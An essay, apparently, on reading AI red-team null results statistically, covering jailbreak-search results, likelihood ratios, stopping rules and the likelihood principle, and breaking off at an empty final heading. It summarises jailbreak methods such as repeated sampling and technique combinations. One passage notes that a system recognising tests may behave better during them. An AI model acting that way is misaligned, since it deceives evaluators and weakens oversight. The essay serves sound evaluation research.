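# Stopping rules, the likelihood principle and selective reporting of red-team results

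## What it means when a red team finds nothing

A red team is a group of people or programs that deliberately tries to make an AI system misbehave to find its weaknesses. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the United States military, which by the 1960s used it for the side that modeled the Soviet Union. With a chatbot, the work consists largely of writing prompts, the messages a user sends to the system, and checking whether the replies contain something the developer wants to prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon. Each try at producing the harmful behavior is an attempt, and it counts as a success if the behavior appears. A campaign is a connected series of attempts in which each may depend on the results of earlier ones. A null result is the outcome of a search that ends without the kind of success sought.

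*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that developers publish null results as evidence that a new system is safe enough to release, and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main empirical basis for oversight. How well a null result can support these uses depends on details of the search that the result alone does not include.

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, ran the same attacks against four leading systems, so the results can be compared. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team collected 67 techniques for getting past a system's safeguards and drew 1,000 combinations of them at random. The team was looking for universal jailbreaks, which unblock most or all of the harmful tasks that the developer wants to block. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it unblocked at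 least three quarters of the test requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and a further 500 combinations that an experienced red-teamer put together by hand also produced none on those two systems.

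FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that this is "not a certificate of safety". Soon afterwards, on 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Their finding does not conflict with that of Timm and colleagues, who sampled 1,000 combinations out of more than 100 million and excluded adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to the target's replies. Finding no universal jailbreak also does not imply that a model gives no harmful replies. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports 620 harmful completions from Fable 5, each confirmed by at least four of five AI judges.

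Any report that a red team found nothing therefore raises the questions of when the search stopped, why it stopped then, and what the report left out.

When a red team stops can determine whether it finds anything. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the red team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new ChatGPT model. If the team had stopped after an afternoon, it would have found nothing. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models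 released six months apart.

Searches also end for different reasons. The booked hours may run out, the testers may lose hope, or the developer may want to ship. Among the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two efforts with outside experts lasted six or seven months. Some of the crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder areas may have gone untested. Statisticians have long disputed whether the stopping rule matters once the data have been collected.

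Only half of those six exercises led to public examples of the harmful behavior found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that both require secrecy from participants in their reward programs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks. They also say that developers grade the severity of reports themselves. A reader may therefore have heard of no jailbreak only because a contract bars the person who found one from disclosing it.

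### The arithmetic of zero successes

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, the probability that a red team would make 299 attempts without a success would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%.

This 5% is the likelihood of the hypothesis that p is 1%, which is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. A likelihood means little until it is compared with the likelihood of another hypothesis. If p were 0.1%, the chance of 299 failed attempts in a row would be 0.999^299, or about 74%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1 to 15, so the clean record is about fifteen times as probable from a system that fails once in a thousand attempts as from one that fails once in a hundred.

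Turning a likelihood ratio into a belief about the system requires prior odds, which are the odds a reader gives to the two hypotheses before seeing the data. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior odds, or the odds after seeing the data, equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The evidence here multiplies every reader's odds on the worse system by 1/15. A reader who began at even odds between 1% and 0.1% ends at 1 to 15, a probability of about 6% for the worse system. A more suspicious reader, who began at nine to one in favor of the worse system, still gives it about 38%.

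The other common way of reading the result uses no prior odds. A p-value is the probability, on some hypothesis, of data at least as extreme as the data observed. Zero successes is the most extreme result in the direction of a low rate, so the p-value against the hypothesis that p is 1% is again 0.99^299, just below the usual threshold of 5%. A larger p would give a smaller p-value. The values of p that such a test does not reject form a confidence interval, and its upper end, here 1%, is the 95% upper confidence bound. The 95% means that, across many repetitions, at least 95 in 100 bounds calculated this way would lie at or above the true rate. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this system's rate is below 1%.

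For small p, the bound is about 3/n. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it became widely known through a 1983 article on medical risk by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use it when reporting series of operations without a complication. By this rule, thirty such operations are compatible with a complication rate as high as one in ten.

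Conclusions from zero counts also depend especially strongly on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers 167 patients who received a new contrast agent for medical imaging, none of whom had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But the older agent had caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. A doctor who expects the new agent to be similar, and is 95% sure beforehand that its rate is below 0.75%, can be 95% sure afterwards that it is below 0.11%. Even priors that statisticians regard as neutral can give very different results. With ten patients and no reactions, the upper limit ranges from almost zero to 24% across these priors.

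In the medical example, background knowledge makes a null result more reassuring than the rule of three suggests, but for universal jailbreaks it makes a null result less reassuring. Someone who knows that AISI has broken every system it tested should start out expecting a jailbreak to exist, and a short search that finds none will do little to change that.

### Two rates decide what a null is worth

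The calculation so far takes a single success rate as a property of the system. Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, objects that the rate belongs to the system and the search together, since a better attacker or a stricter grader changes the number while the system stays the same. The relevant quantities are then two. One, written q₁, is the probability that the search succeeds against a system whose risk is unacceptably high. The other, q₀, is the probability that it succeeds against a system whose risk is acceptable. If the team repeats the whole search n times independently and never succeeds, the likelihood ratio is

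[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

A campaign with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 finds nothing in 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of acceptable ones, so a null result is nine times as probable from an acceptable system. After a null, a reader who began at even odds would put the probability that the system is unsafe at 10%. If q₀ were 0.85 instead, the campaign would find nothing in 15% of acceptable systems, a null would be only 1.5 times as probable from an acceptable system, and the same reader would put the probability at 40%. Five independent nulls from this second campaign would combine to a factor of 7.6, still less than the factor of 9 from a single null in the first. If both rates were 0.9, a null would not change the reader's odds at all. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the argument, and they are not measurements of any real red team.

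Kaur expresses the same results in bits, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds. The single sharp campaign gives 3.17 bits and the five blunt ones give 2.92. Red teams usually publish an attack success rate, which is at best an estimate of q₁ and so does not distinguish the sharp campaign from the blunt ones.

A q₀ near q₁ is plausible when success is defined so loosely that almost any system will eventually meet the definition. Searching for any single harmful reply looks like such a case. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* records 1,315 confirmed harmful completions from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5, although Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak on either system. Still, the formula uses the ratio of the two failure rates, not the difference between the success rates. If a search succeeds against 99% of unsafe systems and 90% of acceptable ones,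 a failed search would shift the odds by a factor of ten, but an acceptable system would pass only one time in ten.

To estimate q₁, a team needs a positive control, a system known to have the weakness, on which it can measure how often its search succeeds. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report the result. In the FAR.AI test, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro partly served as positive controls. The same 1,000 combinations broke both of them repeatedly, so attacks that never work cannot explain the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The control is imperfect, because success against a thinly defended system does not show how often the search would find a gap in a well-defended one. The test also had no positive control for biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four systems. The biological zeros for the two strongest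 could therefore reflect good safeguards or a search that was poor at biology.

The rate q₀ is harder to estimate because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. Kaur advises setting an upper limit on q₀, which gives a lower limit on the evidence. The formula also overstates the evidence from a null result if the system under test can recognize a test and behaves better during one, because the q₁ measured on the control is then too high for the actual target.

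For a fixed list of prompts, q₁ and q₀ are the harm rates per prompt. Kaur calculates how much evidence a clean run on 520 prompts provides for distinguishing an unsafe system from one with half its harm rate. AdvBench, a widely used public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. In the table below, the bits are Kaur's, the third column converts them into ordinary factors, and the last column is (1 − p)^520.

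| Harm rate of the unsafe system | Evidence from a clean run (bits) | Shift in the odds toward safety | Chance that the unsafe system has a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.779 | 13.7 times | 0.5% |
| 1 in 200 | 1.882 | 3.7 times | 7.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.375 | 1.3 times | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.038 | 1.03 times | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 | 1.003 times | 99.5% |

The clean run is substantial evidence at a harm rate of 1%, but almost none at one in 10,000, because the unsafe system would very probably have passed as well. To keep the chance of passing an unsafe system below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts at a harm rate of 1% (the figure from the earlier example), 2,995 at one in 1,000 and 29,956 at one in 10,000. If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, no clean run can even double the odds in favor of the safer system for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000.

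How large a shift a decision needs depends on the stakes. For a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe system a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, Kaur's rule requires a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 at one in 10,000. This suggests that ordinary safety tests are more useful than many of their critics have claimed, but much less useful for rare catastrophes.

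In one of Kaur's comparisons, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with exactly one harmful reply. Both results point toward the safer system, since the unsafe one would have produced about five harmful replies. This comparison is about how often the harm occurs. If the question is whether the system can produce a certain output at all, one reproducible instance practically settles it, and no number of clean prompts provides comparable evidence.

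All of these figures assume that the prompts are approximately independent trials. Real collections tend to violate this assumption because their compilers write many prompts from a few templates, and a system that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to roughly 153 independent ones, and the upper bound from the rule of three rises from about 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation. It also does not address whether the test prompts resemble what attackers will send, and without some assumption linking the two, a clean run places no limit on the harm rate in actual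 use.

### What counts as one trial

Dependence is far stronger within an adaptive campaign. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, basing each on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. The prompts share a single line of thought, so if the expert never thinks of the idea that would have worked, all hundred fail. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

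The conclusion depends heavily on what the evaluator counts as one trial. If the hundred prompts count as independent trials, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3% on the success rate. But if the whole failed campaign is a single trial, then n = 1 and the 95% upper bound on the rate at which such campaigns succeed is 95%, which excludes almost nothing. Kaur considers inflating the count the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the framework in their own favor.

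The work done within a campaign still counts under this accounting. A longer or more skillful campaign has a higher q₁, and if its q₀ stays low, a single null result can provide the same 3.17 bits of evidence as one from the sharp campaign described above. But claiming this requires measuring q₁, which can't be inferred from the number of prompts sent.

The FAR.AI test provides a more reliable count. The team sent several hundred thousand prompts, but the natural unit is the combination of techniques, and the random search tried 1,000 of them. The program that drew the combinations ignored earlier results, so they are close to independent draws from the pool. None worked universally against Fable 5, which gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of the pool that would. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the observed share was 1.8%, and against a system that weak, all 1,000 combinations would fail less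 than once in ten million such tests. The inference is strong, but it applies only to combinations in the pool.

The number of tries an attacker gets matters just as much. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail now and succeed later. If a request succeeds 1% of the time and an attacker can send it 100 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, provided that the tries are independent. A red team that sends the request only once will record a failure 99% of the time, even though an attacker with 100 tries would probably succeed.

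*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that published research mixes up such quantities. It gives two conditions that are together sufficient for comparing two attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities. The second, measurement validity, is that the reported numbers measure those quantities.

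Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is an earlier study of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an openly available model from Meta. That study reported success rates of 89% for an attack called generation exploitation and 31% for one called greedy coordinate gradient, and concluded that generation exploitation was more effective. But generation exploitation drew 392 replies to every request and scored the most promising one, while greedy coordinate gradient used 500 steps to refine a string of characters to add to the request, then drew a single reply. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

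They then tested how much repetition alone can achieve. They took 160 requests from another published comparison and sent each one unaltered to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat up to 50 times, with the randomness of the replies set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original comparison had reached 88%, and many of the others scored below 60%, but that comparison used a different judge, so the figures are only roughly comparable. A red team that reports failure after one reply per request has therefore not ruled out that someone with no skill could succeed by repeating the request.

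Proponents of the argument apply it only to red-teaming used as measurement. They exempt exercises that only seek examples of bad behavior, because one success proves that a weakness exists, however many tries it took. The exemption doesn't cover a null result, which provides no such example, so any value the result has comes from measurement.

Validity fails most easily at the judge, the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each give harmful replies half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge wrongly flags more replies than it misses for the first system and misses more than it wrongly flags for the second.

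When a red team finds nothing, the errors to worry about are successful attacks that were scored as failures. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 replies and found that it had missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and a third of those in biology. They argue that this does not change the ranking of the systems, which is plausible given results of 63 and 18 against zero. The misses matter more for the null results in biology. If they were spread evenly, a method that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, below the 75% that the team required of a universal jailbreak. They are evidently not spread that evenly, because ten of the hand-built combinations met that threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

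## Stopping rules and the likelihood principle

A stopping rule determines when a search or experiment ends. *Theory of Inference* (Rougier, 2017) describes it by the probability, given the record after each observation, that the experimenter will make another. For a plan of exactly 12 attempts, this probability is 1 after each of the first 11 and 0 after the twelfth. A team that never thought about when to stop still had a stopping rule in this sense, though perhaps nobody can reconstruct it.

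A red team may fix the number of attempts in advance, as FAR.AI did when it drew 1,000 random combinations. It may stop at the first success, which is reasonable if one working attack is enough to make the developer revise the system. It may continue until time or money runs out. Or it may stop when the results look good. For a developer who wants to release a system, that could be when the measured success rate drops below some threshold. Searches often combine these rules, for example by stopping at the first success or after two weeks, whichever comes first.

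Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, give the example of an experimenter who stops collecting data because of a dinner date, which they think everyone would consider harmless. The dispute is mainly about stopping rules that depend on the results. Frequentist statisticians judge a method by its error probabilities, meaning how often it would mislead if repeated, so such a rule changes what they can conclude from the data. Bayesian statisticians multiply prior odds by the likelihood ratio, and the rule usually doesn't affect their conclusions.

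### One record, two p-values

Suppose a red team tries an attack 12 times and succeeds three times, with the third success on the twelfth attempt. The developer wants to show that the attack succeeds less than half the time, so the hypothesis to reject is that the success rate p is at least 1/2. The calculation uses p = 1/2, where the p-value is largest.

If the team planned 12 attempts, the results at least as extreme as this one are zero, one, two or three successes. Of the 4,096 equally probable sequences of 12 successes and failures, 299 (1 + 12 + 66 + 220) have three successes or fewer. The p-value is 299/4,096, or 0.073, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

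If the team instead planned to continue until its third success, the uncertain quantity is the number of attempts. The team needs 12 or more attempts if it has at most two successes in the first 11. This happens in 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.033. The developer can now reject the hypothesis, although the team made the same attempts with the same results.

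The p-values differ because a p-value includes the probabilities of results that did not occur, and the plans allow different results. For example, under the fixed plan the team could have succeeded on its first three attempts and then failed nine times, but under the third-success plan it would have stopped after the third attempt.

The two likelihoods differ only by a constant factor. Under the fixed plan, the probability of three successes in 12 attempts is 220p³(1 − p)⁹, because three successes can fall among 12 attempts in 220 ways. Under the third-success plan, the probability of finishing on the twelfth attempt is 55p³(1 − p)⁹, because the last attempt must be a success and the other two can fall among the first 11 in 55 ways. The constants 220 and 55 cancel in the likelihood ratio for any two values of p. Under either plan, a success rate of 1/4 makes the record about 4.8 times as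 probable as a rate of 1/2 does.

The likelihood principle is the claim that, within a statistical model, all the evidence in the data lies in the likelihoods, up to a constant factor. If it is true, the two plans provide the same evidence about p. The stopping rule principle is the narrower claim that an uninformative stopping rule doesn't affect the evidence in the data.

Rougier illustrates the stopping rule principle with an example from the statistician Basu, in which someone tosses a coin and gets tails, head, tails, tails, head, head, tails, head, head, head. The plan may have been to toss ten times, to continue until the sixth head, to continue until three heads in a row, or to continue until heads led tails by two. All four plans would have ended at the tenth toss. According to the stopping rule principle, the sequence provides the same evidence about the coin whichever plan was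 used.

### Why the stopping rule cancels

The stopping rule principle follows from a short calculation. To produce a particular record of n attempts, two things must happen. The attempts must have the results x₁, …, xₙ, and the team must decide to continue after each of the first n − 1 attempts and to stop after the last. The probability of the whole record is therefore a product:

P(record | p) = S × P(x₁, …, xₙ | p)

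Here S is the product of the probabilities of continuing after each earlier attempt and the probability of stopping after attempt n. For the record above, S is 1 under both the fixed plan and the third-success plan, because each plan determines whether the team stops after each attempt. If the team instead flips a coin after every attempt and quits on tails, S is (1/2)¹², or 1/4,096.

Now compare two success rates, a and b, by Bayes' rule:

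posterior odds = prior odds × [S × P(x₁, …, xₙ | a)] / [S × P(x₁, …, xₙ | b)]

S appears above and below the line and cancels. The posterior odds are the same as if the team had fixed n in advance.

The cancellation requires S to be the same for every value of p. This holds when the decision to stop depends only on the recorded results or on something unrelated to p, such as the time of dinner. It may fail under informative stopping, where the testers stop for a reason that provides evidence about p beyond what is in the record. Rougier extends the principle to rules that depend on an unknown quantity unrelated to p, such as the team's budget. This extension needs the further premise that if the conclusion about p would be the same for every possible budget, then not knowing the budget does not matter.

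Many statisticians find the result hard to accept at first. Leonard Savage, an influential Bayesian, learned of it from George Barnard in 1952 and was shocked that a fellow statistician would propose something "so patently wrong". By 1962 he was just as surprised that anyone still resisted an idea "so patently right". Rougier quotes this remark, as do Berger and Wolpert.

### The case for ignoring the plan

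Edwards, Lindman and Savage made the practical case for treating stopping rules as irrelevant in 1963, in a passage that Berger and Wolpert quote. They wrote that many experimenters would like to collect data until they have proved their point, disproved it, or "run out of time, money, or patience". If stopping rules are irrelevant, these experimenters may do so.

Berger and Wolpert describe a dilemma for a scrupulous frequentist whose results become convincing before the planned end of an experiment. Continuing may waste money or endanger patients, but stopping leaves the experimenter with no valid error probabilities to report. Frequentists have designed plans with scheduled opportunities to stop early, but unforeseen events can still disrupt these plans.

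Another objection is that an experimenter's private intentions should not affect the evidence. If an experimenter dies without recording the stopping rule, a frequentist who has every result still cannot calculate the p-value. Or suppose two testers carried out the 12 attempts together, the first planning to stop at the twelfth attempt and the second at the third success. The third success came on the twelfth attempt, so they never noticed the disagreement, but the first would report a p-value of 0.073 and the second 0.033.

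Frequentists can reply that a stopping rule is more than a private thought, because it determines which other results the team could have reported and therefore how often its method would pass a system that should fail. A team can also write the rule down beforehand so that nobody has to guess what it was. Berger and Wolpert agree that anyone who uses frequentist measures must take the stopping rule into account, but they consider this a flaw in the measures.

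They also accept that a Bayesian cannot always ignore what an experimenter was thinking. In one of their examples, a treatment group does not differ significantly from the controls at the 10% level. The experimenter then adds the patients from a second treatment group to the controls, explaining that nobody had expected the second treatment to work, and the difference becomes significant at the 2% level. A frequentist needs to know whether the experimenter had planned this. A Bayesian may be suspicious too, but the suspicion changes only the prior odds, not the likelihoods.

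Wagenmakers, Gronau and Vandekerckhove (2019), in *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*, appeal to how learning works outside statistics. A detective does not reassess the evidence against a suspect in light of a rule for when to end the investigation. Children learning to speak and spam filters learning from new mail do not adjust for stopping rules either. This is a good argument about a learner who sees every observation, but a reader of someone else's report often does not see them all. Engineers also judge spam filters by how often they misclassify mail, which is an error probability.

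Wagenmakers and colleagues also describe a case in which the Bayesian approach can go wrong. They simulate data with no effect and compare the hypothesis of a positive effect with that of a negative one. Neither is true, so the evidence fluctuates, and a patient researcher can wait until it favors the preferred hypothesis. When they instead compare no effect with an alternative, the evidence increasingly supports no effect as the data accumulate. Even though S cancels, then, the choice of when to stop can still mislead a team whose model omits the true hypothesis.

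Berger and Wolpert also argue from average error, a standard that frequentists themselves use. Suppose a coin flip decides between a plan to make one attempt and a plan to stop at the first success or after two attempts. The first attempt succeeds, so either plan ends there. A statistician who adjusts for the plan might estimate the success rate as 1 under the first plan and 0.8 under the second. Answering 0.9 in both cases would reduce the average squared error by 0.01, whatever the true rate is. This gives a frequentist some reason to ignore the plan, but the improvement holds only on average over the coin flip, so a team that always uses the same plan isn't guaranteed it.

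### Birnbaum's argument

None of these arguments forces a frequentist to give up error probabilities. In 1962 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum published a theorem that seemed to, because it derived the likelihood principle from two premises that many frequentists already accepted.

The premise of sufficiency uses the idea of a sufficient statistic, which is a summary of the data that loses no information about the unknown quantity. If a team plans 12 attempts with a constant success rate p, the number of successes is sufficient. Given three successes, each of the 220 possible orders has probability 1/220 whatever p is, so the order provides no further information about p. The sufficiency principle is the claim that two results of the same experiment provide the same evidence if they have the same value of a sufficient statistic.

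The premise of conditionality is that when a random process unrelated to the unknown quantity selects which experiment is done, the result provides the same evidence as if that experiment had been the only one available. Rougier describes a laboratory with an accurate instrument, which is busy 80% of the time, and an inaccurate one that is usually free. If an experimenter finds the accurate instrument free and uses it, the measurement should count as an accurate one, even though there was an 80% chance of having to use the other instrument.

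Gandenberger's *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle* shows how odd it would be to deny conditionality. Without it, a researcher who won a good thermometer in a bet ten years ago, and would otherwise be using a worse one, might have to include the odds of that bet when analyzing today's temperatures.

Birnbaum's proof joins the two premises with an imaginary random choice. In Rougier's version, applied to the red team, a random process selects the fixed plan with probability 1/5 and the third-success plan with probability 4/5. The probability of selecting the fixed plan and then getting three successes is 1/5 × 220p³(1 − p)⁹, or 44p³(1 − p)⁹. The probability of selecting the third-success plan and then finishing on the twelfth attempt is 4/5 × 55p³(1 − p)⁹, which is also 44p³(1 − p)⁹.

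1. Within the combined experiment, these two results are equally probable for every p. A summary that records only that one of them occurred is sufficient, since the chance that it was the fixed plan is one half whatever p is. By sufficiency, the two results provide the same evidence.
2. By conditionality, the result under the fixed plan provides the same evidence within the combined experiment as it would if the fixed plan had been the only one.
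3. By conditionality again, the same holds for the result under the third-success plan.
4. Three successes in 12 attempts therefore provide the same evidence under either plan.

The same steps show that any two results with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence, which is the likelihood principle. If the proof is sound, 0.073 and 0.033 cannot both measure the evidence, and no other quantity that changes with the probabilities of results that did not occur can measure it either.

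Rougier replaces sufficiency with a weaker premise, that two results of one experiment provide the same evidence if they are equally probable under every hypothesis. This premise follows from two simpler claims, that relabeling the results makes no difference and that nothing outside the statistical model matters. Rougier considers these claims and conditionality self-evident, and concludes that we must also accept the likelihood principle.

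### Objections to the proof

Step 1 discards the record of which plan the random process selected, and steps 2 and 3 then use it. Durbin (1970), in *On Birnbaum's Theorem on the Relation Between Sufficiency, Conditionality and Likelihood*, showed that the proof fails if statisticians may condition only on what the most compact sufficient summary retains. In 1975 Kalbfleisch proposed instead that sufficiency not apply to experiments that begin with a random choice between other experiments. Gandenberger reports an objection from Savage that applies to both restrictions. A tiny change in an experiment can make a summary no longer quite sufficient, and under either restriction this could substantially change the conclusion.

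Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, argues that a frequentist can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. In step 1 of the red-team example, a frequentist who treats the two results as one must average over both plans, which gives a p-value of 1/5 × 0.073 + 4/5 × 0.033, or about 0.041. In steps 2 and 3, the frequentist considers only the selected plan, so the two results again have different p-values, 0.073 and 0.033. According to Mayo, the proof appears to work only because it changes how the p-value is calculated partway through.

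Several statisticians replied that this misreads the premises. Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, points out that Birnbaum's conditionality is a claim that two results are equivalent. Mayo treats it as an instruction to calculate with the experiment actually performed. Bjørnstad (2014), in a comment with the same title, also thinks the objection rests on a misunderstanding of the proof. Gandenberger agrees with them and adds that only a frequentist has to turn the premises into instructions about which unobserved results to average over. The theorem was meant to bring out any conflict between these instructions.

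This reply seems right about the logic, but it makes conditionality a stronger premise than it first appeared. A frequentist may agree that a measurement from the accurate instrument should receive that instrument's error rate, without agreeing that a result can have evidential value independently of error rates.

Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, finds a related gap. Conditionality connects pairs of results, and the proof joins these pairs into a chain. But some relations hold for each pair in a chain without holding between its ends. For example, 2 and 6 share a factor greater than 1, as do 6 and 3, but 2 and 3 do not. Extending this relation along chains would make it useless, because it would then relate every whole number above 1 to every other. Evans argues that accepting conditionality for each pair does not commit anyone to accepting it for the two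 ends of a chain.

He gives an experiment with two hypotheses whose result is two numbers, each either 1 or 2. Each number on its own has the same distribution under both hypotheses, so conditionality permits conditioning on either number. Suppose both numbers are 1. If the analysis conditions on the first number, the standard estimate picks the right hypothesis with probability 1/2 when the first hypothesis is true and 3/4 when the second is true. If it conditions on the second number, these probabilities are 1/3 and 5/6. Conditionality makes each analysis equivalent to the same original result, and therefore to the other analysis, even though the two differ in reliability for a frequentist.

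Evans also proves that, once chains are allowed, conditionality alone implies the likelihood principle, without sufficiency. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, have since verified versions of Birnbaum's and Evans's results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For experiments with finitely many results, they prove that four conditionality steps are enough to connect any two results with proportional likelihoods.

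The mathematics is therefore settled, at least for finite experiments. According to Lincovil Curivil and Patriota, the remaining dispute is over how to express conditionality. If every result has a single thing called its evidence, and conditionality means that two results have the same evidence, then equality passes along the chain. But conditionality need not take this form. They mention earlier proposals in which conditioning refines the evidence instead of leaving it unchanged, so steps in opposite directions would not combine into an equality.

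They also show that a common kind of p-value, based on the likelihood ratio, always respects sufficiency but violates conditionality, so anyone who defends it has to reject conditionality. In their example, the observed result of one experiment has probability 0.1 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under the other. In a second experiment, the corresponding probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. The likelihoods are proportional, but the p-values against the first hypothesis are 0.1 and 0.2.

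### A second proof, and what remains in dispute

Gandenberger's proof is designed to work even under the restrictions of Durbin and Kalbfleisch. It keeps conditionality, but only for experiments selected by an overt random process, such as a coin flip. It replaces sufficiency with the premise that running an experiment in one stage or two makes no difference to the evidence, provided that every result keeps the same probability. For example, if several red regions are known to cover exactly half of a spinner, spinning it once is equivalent to flipping a fair coin to choose between red and the other colors, then spinning a dial that has only the chosen part.

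Let f be the probability of the result that actually occurred, which depends on the unknown quantity. In simplified form, the proof imagines a one-stage experiment with these probabilities:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | f/2 (the observed result) | (1 − f)/2 (all other results) |
| Bottom row | (1 − f)/2 | f/2 |

The top row is the original experiment with every probability halved, so its probabilities sum to one half, as do those in the first column. The new premise makes the imaginary experiment equivalent to one in which a coin selects a row. Conditionality then implies that the result in the top left corner provides the same evidence as it does in the original experiment. The imaginary experiment is also equivalent to one in which a coin selects a column, so the top left result provides the same evidence as a success in an experiment with only two outcomes,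 where success has probability f.

With different weights, the construction leads to the same two-outcome experiment from any other result with proportional likelihoods. In the red-team example, both plans lead to an experiment in which success has probability 220p³(1 − p)⁹, so the two results must provide the same evidence.

The proof answers the objections of Durbin, whose restriction would now block it only in special cases, and Kalbfleisch, whose restriction it already meets. Evans is less likely to be satisfied, because the proof splits one experiment in two different ways and treats both as equally good. Gandenberger considers this step explicitly, using a more complicated spinner, and concludes that the possibility of a second split does not weaken the case for the first.

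By March 1970, Birnbaum himself had given up the likelihood principle, as he wrote in a letter to *Nature* that Mayo reprints in *Blogging Birnbaum* (2012). He had come to prefer what he called the confidence concept, under which an account of evidence is plausible only if it rarely finds strong evidence for a false hypothesis over a true one, and finds it much more often when the favored hypothesis is true. Likelihoods alone did not give him this control over error. He did not withdraw the proof, and Gandenberger notes that he was still refining it in 1972. He had changed his mind about a premise, and later blamed the unqualified form of conditionality for leading him to the "monster" of the likelihood principle.

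Gandenberger defends the likelihood principle but argues that its practical consequences are limited. The principle implies that p-values do not measure evidence, but it rules out using them only if statistical methods should above all track evidence. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who founded much of frequentist testing, justified their tests as rules for making decisions with known long-run error rates. A regulator who wants to limit how many unsafe systems pass a test could accept Birnbaum's theorem and still insist on knowing the stopping rule.

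Bayesians depend less on the proof because they reach the principle another way. Evans's 2014 *Discussion* of Mayo's article points out that a form of the principle follows from conditional probability for anyone who starts with a proper prior. *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing', 'evil demon' or 'determinist' hypothesis* (2015) suggests that the proof may be a side issue for likelihood's other supporters too, since they can adopt the principle as a basic postulate.

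Not all Bayesians follow the likelihood principle strictly, however. Some choose their priors by a formula that depends on the design of the experiment. One widely used formula, named after Harold Jeffreys, gives different priors for the fixed plan and the third-success plan. After three successes in 12 attempts, the posterior mean of p is 0.27 under the fixed plan and 0.24 under the third-success plan. The stopping rule affects the conclusion through the prior, even though S has cancelled from the likelihoods.

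Both sides accept that the likelihood principle applies within a model. The model in the examples above treats attempts as independent, each with the same chance of success. If a red team learns as it goes, this model is wrong, and the principle cannot be used to find a better one. Mayo stresses that checking the model is compatible with accepting the principle.

### Where the schools agree

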